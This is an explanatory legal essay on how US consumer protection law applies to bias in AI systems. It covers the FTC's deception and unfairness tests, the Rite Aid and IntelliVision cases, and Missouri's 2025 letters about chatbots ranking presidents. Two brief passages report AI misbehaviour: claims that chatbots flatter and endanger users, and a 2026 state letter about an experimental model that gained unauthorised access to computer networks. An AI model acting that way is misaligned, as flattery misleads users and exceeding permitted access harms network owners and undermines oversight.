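# Consumer protection law and the dispute over whose values AI models encode

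## What consumer protection law forbids, and how a model comes to hold values

Consumer protection law forbids businesses from misleading their customers or harming them unfairly. The main US provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state has a comparable law. These laws do not mention ideology, but in the 2020s officials and campaigners have invoked them against AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

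Some officials say that chatbots lean left and that their makers hide it. Others say that algorithms treat minority groups worse, or that chatbots flatter and endanger their users. Under Section 5, all of these complaints must meet the same short tests, which grew out of cases about goods such as weight-loss products and television antennas.

### Deception

Congress banned deceptive practices without defining them. The working definition comes from the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to the chairman of a House committee in which the agency distilled its past cases into three elements:

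1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision or conduct about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a claim deceived anyone. Before 1983 it had to prove even less, only a "capacity to deceive," according to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, so sellers are not liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member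 of that group would react.

A company can mislead in three ways. An express claim states its meaning outright, as in "this chatbot has no political bias". An implied claim is one that consumers take from the whole presentation although the seller never states it. To identify one, the FTC looks at the entire document, how its phrases are placed together and the nature of the transaction, and sometimes it needs outside evidence of what reasonable consumers understood. Merely selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, a rule that clearly applies to products sold to answer questions. An omission is deceptive if it leaves out something consumers need to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading them, but not simply because the missing fact would have been useful.

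The difference matters most when the FTC has to prove materiality. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the seller meant to imply it, or if it concerns a central characteristic of the product, such as its purpose, safety, efficacy or cost. For other claims it may need evidence, such as a reliable survey or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature.

Two limits in the 1983 statement bear on chatbots. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand where the opinion comes from and how far it can be trusted, but it will act if the opinion is not honestly held or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. It also ignores puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary customers do not take seriously. What counts as puffery is hard to predict, and the agency once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television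 antenna. Fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without any falsehood. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh. The law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that deception involves no such weighing of injury against benefits. An official who objects to a model's answers therefore has less to prove under deception, provided there is a claim to challenge.

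The unfairness test used to be much looser. In 1964 the FTC's criteria included whether a practice offended public policy and whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". J. Howard Beales, a former director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, describes what followed as the "rise, fall, and resurrection" of unfairness. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC stopped treating immorality as an independent ground for finding a practice unfair. It added that it would not prohibit an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' "tastes or social beliefs", and that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. Congress went further in 1994 by enacting the present test, under which public policy may count as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for the finding.

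So a commissioner who finds a chatbot's views on immigration offensive has no unfairness case on that ground alone. A chatbot that puts its users' health at risk could give rise to a case, because unwarranted health and safety risks count as injury under the 1980 letter. A small harm to many people can also be substantial.

### Who can bring a case

The FTC issues a complaint and holds a hearing, after which it can order the company to stop the practice. The company may ask a federal court of appeals to review that order. A company that violates a final order faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation under the statute's text, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $50,000. Customers cannot sue under Section 5.

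State attorneys general enforce the state consumer statutes, many of which also let customers sue. These laws often copy Section 5 but not its later refinements. The law firm Ellis & Winters (2014) complained that North Carolina's courts, applying a statute that follows Section 5, used an unfairness standard that was "no more than a list of adjectives" and gave no way to predict how a case would end. The adjectives include "immoral" and "unethical", which the FTC stopped relying on in 1980. Federal law does not generally override such statutes, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, observed in its *Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression* that courts let them operate alongside the FTC Act.

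A company can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, when a rival's false or misleading advertising harms its sales or reputation. An AI developer could in principle use the act to challenge another developer's claim of neutrality.

Congress deliberately kept Section 5 general, as the FTC explained in 1980, because any fixed list of bad practices would go out of date or leave loopholes. When the product is an answer to a political question, someone has to decide what a reasonable consumer expects of that answer, and officials with different politics are likely to decide differently.

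### Where values enter a model

If a user asks a model to rank the last five governors of their state from best to worst, the answer depends on choices that developers make at several stages.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that they choose. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training sets of three open models and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the documents in the initial training sets had a political leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of 1.66 to roughly 6.3. The gap was widest in a set of example conversations for later training. The models' stances on eight policy issues correlated strongly (0.88) with the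 stances in their training text, though a correlation across eight issues cannot prove that the text caused the models' stances. The labelling was imperfect, but in validation it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the count may understate the gap. After only this first stage of training, a model might answer the request about governors with a list that echoes what people have written about them online, or it might continue with another quiz question.

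Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations, and their choice of examples can quickly change its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama 3 model separately on two popular datasets and asked it questions about immigration. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral answers or refuse. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training run. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Nothing suggests that the makers of either dataset had immigration policy in mind. A model asked about the governors might decline or produce a list, depending on the examples used to train it.

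The developer then trains the model on feedback. People or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard feedback datasets did little to change the model's existing values, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same ones. When the researchers built pairs that did differ in values, the model's values changed by an amount that depended on the training method.

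Such training can greatly change a model's political answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They fine-tuned copies of one base model on eleven mixtures, from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones. Among the models' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. On questions covered in training, a majority in the data became a larger majority in the answers, although this effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. A developer with no political aim can therefore end up selling a slanted model because one side was somewhat more common in the training data.

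Large developers also write a specification of how they want the model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and train the model towards it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI accepts that what counts as "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". It makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also reflects commercial interests, since its goals include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Under a specification of this kind, the model might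 set out several standards for judging governors and let the user choose between them.

The last choices come after training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company puts before the user's conversation, and a filter is separate software that can block a request or an answer. A newspaper that builds a chatbot on someone else's model might instruct it never to rank living politicians, and a filter might replace any ranking with a stock refusal during an election. Some models' answers are easier to change at this point than others'. Liu and colleagues tested an "override" intervention that leaves the trained model unchanged. It flipped 58 percent of answers in models that had been neutral after both training stages, and 2 percent in models that had leaned Republican after both.

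Commercial chatbots differ on requests like this. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen reported asking three of them for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first. ChatGPT followed with Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King, Claude with King and Henry Ford, and Gemini with Ford and King. ZwillGen asked each chatbot only one question, so the comparison is just an illustration. The firm used it to oppose the FTC's 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed "steering" of AI answers as deceptive. It argued that a model has no natural state from which a developer could steer it.

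ZwillGen is right on the technical point that no chatbot on sale gives an untouched "raw" answer. Even a model fresh from its initial training reflects somebody's selection of text, and the chatbot a consumer pays for has been through the later stages of training as well. Developers can still deceive people about their models, because a regulator can compare the product with what the developer promised. ZwillGen accepts this, and would have the FTC ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for those claims.

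### Claims about a model and statements by a model

Most of the legal disputes over AI and values depend on whether an official is attacking a claim about a model, such as "Our chatbot does not favour any party", or a statement by a model, such as "Governor Smith was the worst of the five".

The marketing claim fits the deception test easily. In its guidance on food advertising, the FTC describes the first step of any deception analysis as identifying the representations that an advertisement makes. The representation here is express, so the FTC presumes it is material. The remaining question is whether it is false, and answering that requires measurement.

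The ranking of governors fits the deception test badly. It is not obviously a representation by the company about its products, and it looks more like an opinion than a fact. The First Amendment may also protect it from government correction. The FTC (2016) restated the test in a later policy statement, which it confined to commercial speech. ICLE, which is generally wary of regulation, would let the agency pursue concrete falsehoods in AI marketing but holds that disagreement alone with a chatbot's answer would not ordinarily establish a violation. The 1983 statement gives that position good support.

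ICLE is less convincing on disclaimers. It argues that reasonable consumers have little reason to expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality, because the major developers warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, says that accuracy "will never reach 100%." But a customer who reads that answers may be wrong does not learn that they lean to one side, and a disclaimer deep in the terms of service may not correct a misleading impression anyway.

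The two categories also overlap in practice. If a company advertises neutrality, a large sample of lopsided answers is evidence that the advertisement is false, even though no single answer is unlawful. An official can also argue that selling a question-answering product implies a promise of straight answers, so a hidden slant breaks that promise even if the company never mentioned politics. This argument treats slanted output as deceptive marketing, and it is only as strong as the evidence of what consumers expect.

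Model specifications fall between the two. OpenAI describes its own as a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", which would make it hard to treat every lapse as a broken promise. But the same document repeats a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. That is a specific statement about the company's conduct, which an investigator with access to the system messages could check.

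## Federal cases over biased algorithms and claims of unbiased AI, 2021 to 2025

The FTC applied Section 5 to biased AI several years before the disputes over chatbots' politics. It was then concerned with discrimination by race and sex, and it used the statute's bans on both unfair and deceptive practices.

### The 2021 guidance

In April 2021 the FTC published a blog post by Elisa Jillson, *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*, on three laws that a company could break with a biased algorithm. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an algorithm contributes to a denial of employment, housing, credit or insurance, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Section 5 of the FTC Act is broader and covers most businesses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), in *FTC Warns of Greater Scrutiny Over Biased AI*, took the post to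 mean that the agency believed it could penalise companies for selling or using "racially biased algorithms".

The privacy group EPIC (2021), in *FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act*, reported that selling or using a racially biased algorithm was "an unfair and deceptive trade practice". Unfairness and deception are separate claims. Selling a biased algorithm is deceptive only if the seller has said or implied that it is fair. If the objection is to the bias itself, the FTC has to prove unfairness, which requires substantial injury. The post addressed both claims by advising companies not to exaggerate whether an algorithm gives unbiased results and to do more good than harm.

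The law firm Wiley, in *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, called the FTC's guidance a step forward for Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the acting chair, who wanted to promote racial equity through consumer protection.

### Rite Aid

In December 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which from 2012 to 2020 had used facial recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from poor-quality images, and trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The software compared customers' faces on camera with the list. When the confidence score for a match passed a set threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones, generally without the score.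 Employees were instructed to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before deploying it, and its first vendor had disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Some of the mistakes should have been obvious. One watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country in five days. Staff in the Bronx added another entry in May 2020 that generated over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles.

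Employees acted on many of these false matches by following customers, searching them, accusing them of theft in front of family or coworkers, and making them leave without the medicines they had come to buy. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother then missed work because the child was so upset. These injuries go beyond the emotional harm that the FTC had said in 1980 would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Customers could hardly have avoided them, since Rite Aid did not disclose the system and told its staff not to reveal it.

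The FTC also alleged that the harm fell especially on Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, partly because of where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Customers in those areas faced a higher risk of a false match even if the software was equally accurate for everyone.

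The software's alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian, and for people with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and staff called the police before they realised the mistake.

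This evidence is indirect. The FTC gave no false-match rates by race, and it could not have calculated reliable ones from Rite Aid's records because employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome. In its press release, the FTC still stated as fact that the technology was more likely to produce false positives in stores in Black and Asian communities. The evidence in the complaint makes this likely but includes no direct measurement of it.

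The settlement bars Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid must delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses another biometric security system, it must notify the people it enrols and stop using the system if the company cannot control the risks. All three sitting commissioners approved the settlement. Because Rite Aid settled, no court ruled on whether its conduct was unfair.

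### IntelliVision

IntelliVision Technologies, a San Jose company, sells face recognition software that manufacturers build into home security systems and touch panels. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website and attributed this to training on "millions of faces". In December 2024 the FTC charged it with deception.

The FTC set out its evidence in the complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.* IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition and publishes the results. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 for how often they failed to match two images of the same person. The trade publication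 Biometric Update found that one of them ranked somewhat better, 74th and 95th, in two categories of a different NIST test. IntelliVision had claimed to use millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

The FTC charged that IntelliVision's claims of zero bias were false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for them when it made them. Under a policy dating from the 1980s, the FTC expects advertisers to have such evidence before they make a claim. IntelliVision had no testing to support a claim of zero bias. The FTC did not have to prove how biased the software was, and its complaint does not quantify the bias.

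The FTC made its order final in January 2025 after receiving no public comments. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and from claiming the software is free of bias without competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and each violation could cost up to $51,744. It does not require IntelliVision to make its software equally accurate for everyone, so the company can keep selling the same product if it describes the product truthfully.

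All five commissioners, Democrats and Republicans, voted for the case. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became chair in 2025, wrote separately about the word "bias". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he did not want the case to establish that an unbiased system must have equal error rates across race and sex. He wrote that others might define bias by what the developers intended, by how carefully they avoided artificial disparities in training, or by whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world. He considered the question "open to philosophical and political dispute" and declined to settle it.

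Ferguson still voted against IntelliVision because the company had created the ambiguity. It could have specified what it meant by bias but left consumers to work that out, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim. One such interpretation was that error rates were equal, which IntelliVision could not support. This reasoning applies the 1983 rule on advertisements with two reasonable meanings. It also lets commissioners agree that a company has broken the law even when they disagree about what fairness requires.

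### Why "unbiased" can have two incompatible meanings

Suppose a lender uses an algorithm to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. In Group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in Group B, 30 would. In both groups, the algorithm approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would not, so its error rates are the same for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
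| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, would not repay | 4 | 7 |
| Total approved | 52 | 31 |

The lender can truthfully say that its algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, even though it approves 52 percent of one group and only 31 percent of the other. A disparate-impact claim starts from this kind of gap in approval rates.

The lender could equalise the approval rates, but the error rates would then no longer be equal. If it approved 52 people from Group B, where only 30 would repay, at least 22 of the approvals would go to people who would not. That is 31 percent of the 70 applicants in Group B who would not repay, compared with 10 percent in Group A. If the lender instead cut approvals in Group A to 31, it would reject at least 29 of the 60 applicants there who would repay, or 48 percent, compared with 20 percent in Group B.

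The conflict is general. If a share *r* of a group would repay, and the algorithm approves a share *t* of good applicants and a share *f* of bad ones, the group's approval rate is *rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is the difference in *r* times (*t* − *f*), here 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate or if the algorithm approves good and bad applicants equally often, which would make it useless.

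The figures cannot determine which definition is right. Someone who attributes Group B's lower repayment rate to past discrimination may want equal approval rates, while someone who thinks a lender should only predict repayment may want equal error rates. Ferguson's approach avoids that choice but severely restricts sellers. If both readings of "no racial bias" are reasonable, a company cannot substantiate the phrase for a product like this one and has to make a narrower claim, such as "equally accurate for both groups". "Politically unbiased" has a similar problem, because some customers will expect equal treatment of both parties and others accuracy, whichever party it helps.

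### How much each case left to judgment

Anyone with suitable test data can check a claim about error rates, but finding a practice unfair requires deciding which harms count and how much. The IntelliVision and Rite Aid cases mostly fit this distinction. A commissioner could see that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claim of "zero" bias without adopting a theory of racial justice. In Rite Aid, the FTC had to conclude that the harm outweighed the benefits. It did so in one sentence of its complaint, without estimating how much theft the system prevented, which officials more worried about shoplifting might have wanted to know.

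The contrast between Rite Aid and IntelliVision is easy to overstate. Much of the Rite Aid evidence was numerical, and few people of any politics would defend searching a child because of a match from untested software. The formal charge concerned false matches in general and did not mention race, so it would probably have stood even if they had affected all groups equally. In IntelliVision, someone still had to choose which groups to compare and which errors to count. If the company had advertised "minimal bias", the FTC would also have had to decide how large a gap is too large.

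A bigger weakness of deception cases is that they require the seller to have made a claim. If IntelliVision had sold the same software without mentioning bias, the FTC would have had to argue that the product itself implied equal performance. Companies can respond to such cases by promising less and changing nothing else. The 2021 guidance offered unfairness as a way to pursue sellers who make no promises.

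### What the FTC withdrew after January 2025

The agency abandoned that approach under President Trump. It removed AI-related blog posts published under Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair, including "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", according to a *Wired* report relayed in Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. The April 2021 post predates Khan's tenure, and it is unclear whether the agency removed it too.

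The first AI order that the FTC reversed concerned fake reviews, not discrimination. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with deception and unfairness, alleging that the feature was likely useful only for producing fake reviews and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The resulting order banned Rytr from offering any such service. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Ferguson, warned that the order risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", according to Mondaq.

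On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to set the order aside. Inside Privacy reported that this was the agency's first action under a July 2025 White House instruction to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. The FTC concluded that the facts in its original complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), it also objected to condemning a service merely because somebody could misuse it. Fake reviews remained unlawful. The law firm Reed Smith noted that about half an hour after announcing the decision, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on reviews. The reversal narrowed the liability of companies that make general-purpose tools, but it does not weaken the IntelliVision order, which concerns a company's claims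 about its own product.

The FTC formally abandoned the 2021 theory on 7 August 2026, declaring in a policy statement that Section 5 "contains no antidiscrimination cause of action, let alone a disparate-impact one". It accepted that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans intentional discrimination but denied that the act allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor pointed out that the FTC also gave up its earlier position that discrimination can itself be an unfair practice. The agency loosened the terms of three Biden-era settlements to match the new policy, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

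The FTC's textual argument is weaker than it sounds. Section 5 does not mention facial recognition or fake reviews either, because Congress deliberately left it general. The agency's better argument is that a duty to avoid affecting groups differently could extend to nearly everything a business does. As the FTC said in its announcement, "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". The injury test in the 1994 statute would exclude many of those cases, but officials would still have wide discretion over the rest.

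Critics dispute the FTC's reading of the credit statute in particular. The advocacy group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the statute authorises disparate-impact claims. A policy statement cannot repeal a law, and a later administration could withdraw the statement. Fourteen state attorneys general say in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that protections against disparate impact remain enforceable. Some states also impose their own duties on AI systems.

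A month before the August statement, the FTC had proposed treating as deceptive some undisclosed efforts to correct AI answers for historical injustice. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objected that testing for bias and removing it makes a system more accurate. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) argued in *Comments of Free Press* that the proposal abandoned the narrow approach of cases such as IntelliVision, where the FTC had challenged specific claims about what a product could do.

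## Missouri's demand for records on how chatbots rank presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, invoked a state consumer statute and asked four large AI developers to account for their chatbots' answers about President Trump. Unlike the FTC's case against IntelliVision, which began with a claim on the company's website, Bailey's inquiry began with the chatbots' answers.

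### The prompt and the letters

The answers came from MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group that monitors technology companies for liberal bias. On 23 June 2025, it asked six chatbots to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst" on antisemitism (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Bailey later wrote to the makers of four of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Developer | Answer | Letter from Bailey |
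|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Trump last, Biden first | Yes |
| Meta AI | Meta | Trump last, Biden first | Yes |
| Gemini | Google | Trump last | Yes |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Declined to rank | Yes |
| Grok | xAI | Trump first | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Trump first | No |

Four of the chatbots cited Trump's response to a 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, after which he said there were "very fine people on both sides", but they judged it differently. Gemini and ChatGPT counted his response against him. Grok added that he later condemned neo-Nazis, and DeepSeek credited him with a hard line against extremism. Meta AI faulted Trump for "overreach" in threatening Harvard's tax-exempt status over alleged antisemitism. It ranked Biden first, though it acknowledged that its search results had no direct information on Biden's stance.

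The Jewish Telegraphic Agency later put the question to ChatGPT. According to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*, the chatbot cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal.

Bailey's letters went out on 9 July. Writing to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) listed reasons to rank Trump higher: he had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states, and supported Israel militarily and economically, and he has Jewish relatives. Bailey claimed authority under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's consumer statute, and made four requests:

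1. Say whether the company has ever had a policy or practice of designing its algorithms to disfavour people for their political affiliation or policy positions, or to have a "disparate effect" on them.
2. Say whether it has reason to believe that its algorithms do this in practice.
3. Hand over all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce "a deliberately curated response".
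4. Hand over all documents and communications about the reasoning, training data, weighting or design that led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably, including any about favouring "certain narratives" of the nation's founding over historical fact.

The third request could cover nearly every document about how a company trains a language model, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

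Bailey's office called these "formal demand letters", but he asked for "voluntary compliance" and named no penalty for refusing. He asked Microsoft to reply at its "earliest convenience" and to get in touch if it needed more than 30 days. A civil investigative demand is stronger, because an attorney general can ask a court to enforce it.

### The mistake about Copilot

Bailey told Microsoft that Copilot had rated Trump "dead last". His only source for the test was MRC Free Speech America's report, which lists Copilot as the chatbot that would not answer. The Missouri Attorney General's Office contradicted him in its press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, by naming only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last, although it also accused Copilot of a "deeply misleading" answer.

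Bailey asked Microsoft for every record behind a ranking that Copilot had not produced, which suggests that his office adapted one text for four companies. He sent nothing to xAI, although Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler", as Platformer noted. If Bailey had been concerned with how chatbots handle antisemitism in general, Grok would have been an obvious one to ask about.

### The threat over Section 230

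Bailey also warned that the companies might lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers" if their chatbots gave slanted answers. He meant Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that other people create. Under that law, someone defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue the author but not Meta.

Section 230 immunity depends on who created the content, not on whether the content is neutral, as Brown (2025) explained in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. If a chatbot's answer counts as the developer's own content, the developer has no immunity for it, however balanced the answer is. Losing the immunity would not make the answer illegal, because a plaintiff would still need to show that it broke some other law. How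 far Section 230 covers AI answers is a real question, but Bailey's threat does not depend on it.

### What happened to the inquiry

No lawsuit or settlement over the letters appears to have followed. Catherine Hanaway has since succeeded Bailey as attorney general, and the office's website now files his announcement under "OLD Bailey Press Releases". Missouri remains interested in AI companies, but on other grounds. In August 2026 the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), including Missouri, wrote to OpenAI with safety concerns about an experimental model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks.

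### The complaint under the deception test

Missouri's courts interpret their own statute and may require the state to prove less than the FTC's three elements. The elements are still a useful guide to what Bailey would have had to prove.

Bailey first had to identify a representation the companies had made. He wrote that he was concerned about "the representations you make about your services" but quoted none. He came closest with a sarcastic paraphrase, saying the public is "supposed to believe" that chatbots "simply ferret out facts" and present them without distortion or bias. His office accused the companies of "advertising themselves to be neutral", again without quoting an advertisement. The FTC, by contrast, could quote IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias". Bailey would have needed to rely on an implied claim, and probably to produce a survey or similar evidence that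 consumers take a chatbot's marketing as a promise of political neutrality.

He also had to prove that the claim was likely to mislead, and a ranking is poor evidence of that. Brown argued that no honest judge would find an objective answer to who was the "best president" on any matter, because the answer depends on the reader's values. The prompt doesn't specify what to count, so people with different priorities could all argue from accurate facts. Someone who cares most about policy towards Israel will stress the embassy and the Abraham Accords, while someone who cares about rhetoric will stress Charlottesville. A third person might blame Biden, using the Anti-Defamation League figures cited by MRC Free Speech America, which show that antisemitic incidents rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024.

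Brown's point does not defeat the whole complaint. The FTC will treat an opinion as deceptive if listeners reasonably take it for fact, and some users may read a chatbot's confidently worded numbered list that way. The answers also contained factual statements that Bailey could have challenged individually. MRC Free Speech America objected that Gemini quoted the "very fine people" remark without Trump's clarification that he did not mean the neo-Nazis, an omission anyone can check against a transcript.

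A misleading sentence in one answer still proves little about how a company describes its product. The group reported only one answer from each chatbot, though a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. It also recorded the training cutoff each chatbot gave, which was October 2023 for ChatGPT and February 2025 for Grok. The models had therefore not learned from the same data, although ChatGPT could supplement its training with a web search.

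Bailey had a stronger argument on materiality than his critics acknowledged. Brown observed that conservatives unhappy with Twitter had moved to platforms such as Gab, and that many liberals left for Bluesky after Elon Musk bought Twitter, to show that dissatisfied users can leave without the government's help. Her examples also imply that perceived slant affects which products people use, which is what materiality requires. But Bailey offered no evidence that Missourians chose or paid for a chatbot because they thought it neutral about presidents, and a customer who subscribes for help with spreadsheets may not care whether it is.

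### Bailey's best argument

Bailey had a better argument that did not depend on the ranking. Companies market chatbots as reliable sources of fact, and users cannot inspect how they were trained. A developer that secretly trained its model to disfavour one party would be hiding something many customers would want to know. Bailey asked about this practice in his first request. If the records had shown that a company advertising neutrality gave an instruction to mark Trump down, Missouri would have had a plausible deception case. Lawyers writing for businesses took the letters seriously on this basis. *State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025) described the letters as an inquiry into alleged misrepresentations and paired them with a Massachusetts settlement announced the same week, in which a student loan company resolved allegations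 that included a possible disparate impact from AI models.

Brown found it "laughable" that companies would undermine products on which they spend fortunes by deliberately biasing their chatbots against Trump. Brown may well be right, but a chatbot can also become slanted by accident. An accidental slant could make a company's claim of neutrality false, though it would not support Bailey's suggestion that the companies were deliberately distorting facts.

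Bailey's requests went well beyond what his best argument needed. An investigator testing a neutrality claim would want the company's advertising, its instructions to the model and its own measurements of slant. Bailey also asked about any "disparate effect" on people because of their politics, which a model could have even if the company had misled nobody. The FTC's Republican leadership rejected similar reasoning about race and sex in August 2026.

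Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, applied the same theory to a news feed in a 2026 letter to Apple about an alleged slant in Apple News. Other publishers write the articles, so the complaint has to concern how Apple selects them. The facts are easier to establish than in Missouri's case, because anyone can count which outlets appear, whereas a chatbot's slant depends heavily on the questions it is asked. The legal difficulty is much the same, because a lopsided selection is deceptive only if Apple has told its users, or led them to believe, that it selects stories on some other basis.

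### How a demand can work without a ruling

An official can influence a company by demanding records, even if no court ever considers the demand. Searching for "all documents" on training and having lawyers review them is expensive, and the records may include trade secrets and embarrassing emails. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that officials can use messages in which employees criticise conservatives to shame a company publicly and press for policy changes. The announcement of an inquiry is itself bad publicity for a company that wants to stay on good terms with the administration. Google and OpenAI had reason to want that, as each won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million that month.

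Douek concluded that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if companies would rather appease officials than resist them. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. Platformer noted that after years of conservative complaints about social media, Meta had stopped fact-checking political speech and YouTube had stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Those companies may have had other reasons to change course, and there is no public evidence that Bailey's letters changed any chatbot.

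Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank the presidents. Declining such questions would be the easiest course for a developer that wanted to avoid trouble, but the only chatbots in the test whose makers received no letter had ranked Trump first.

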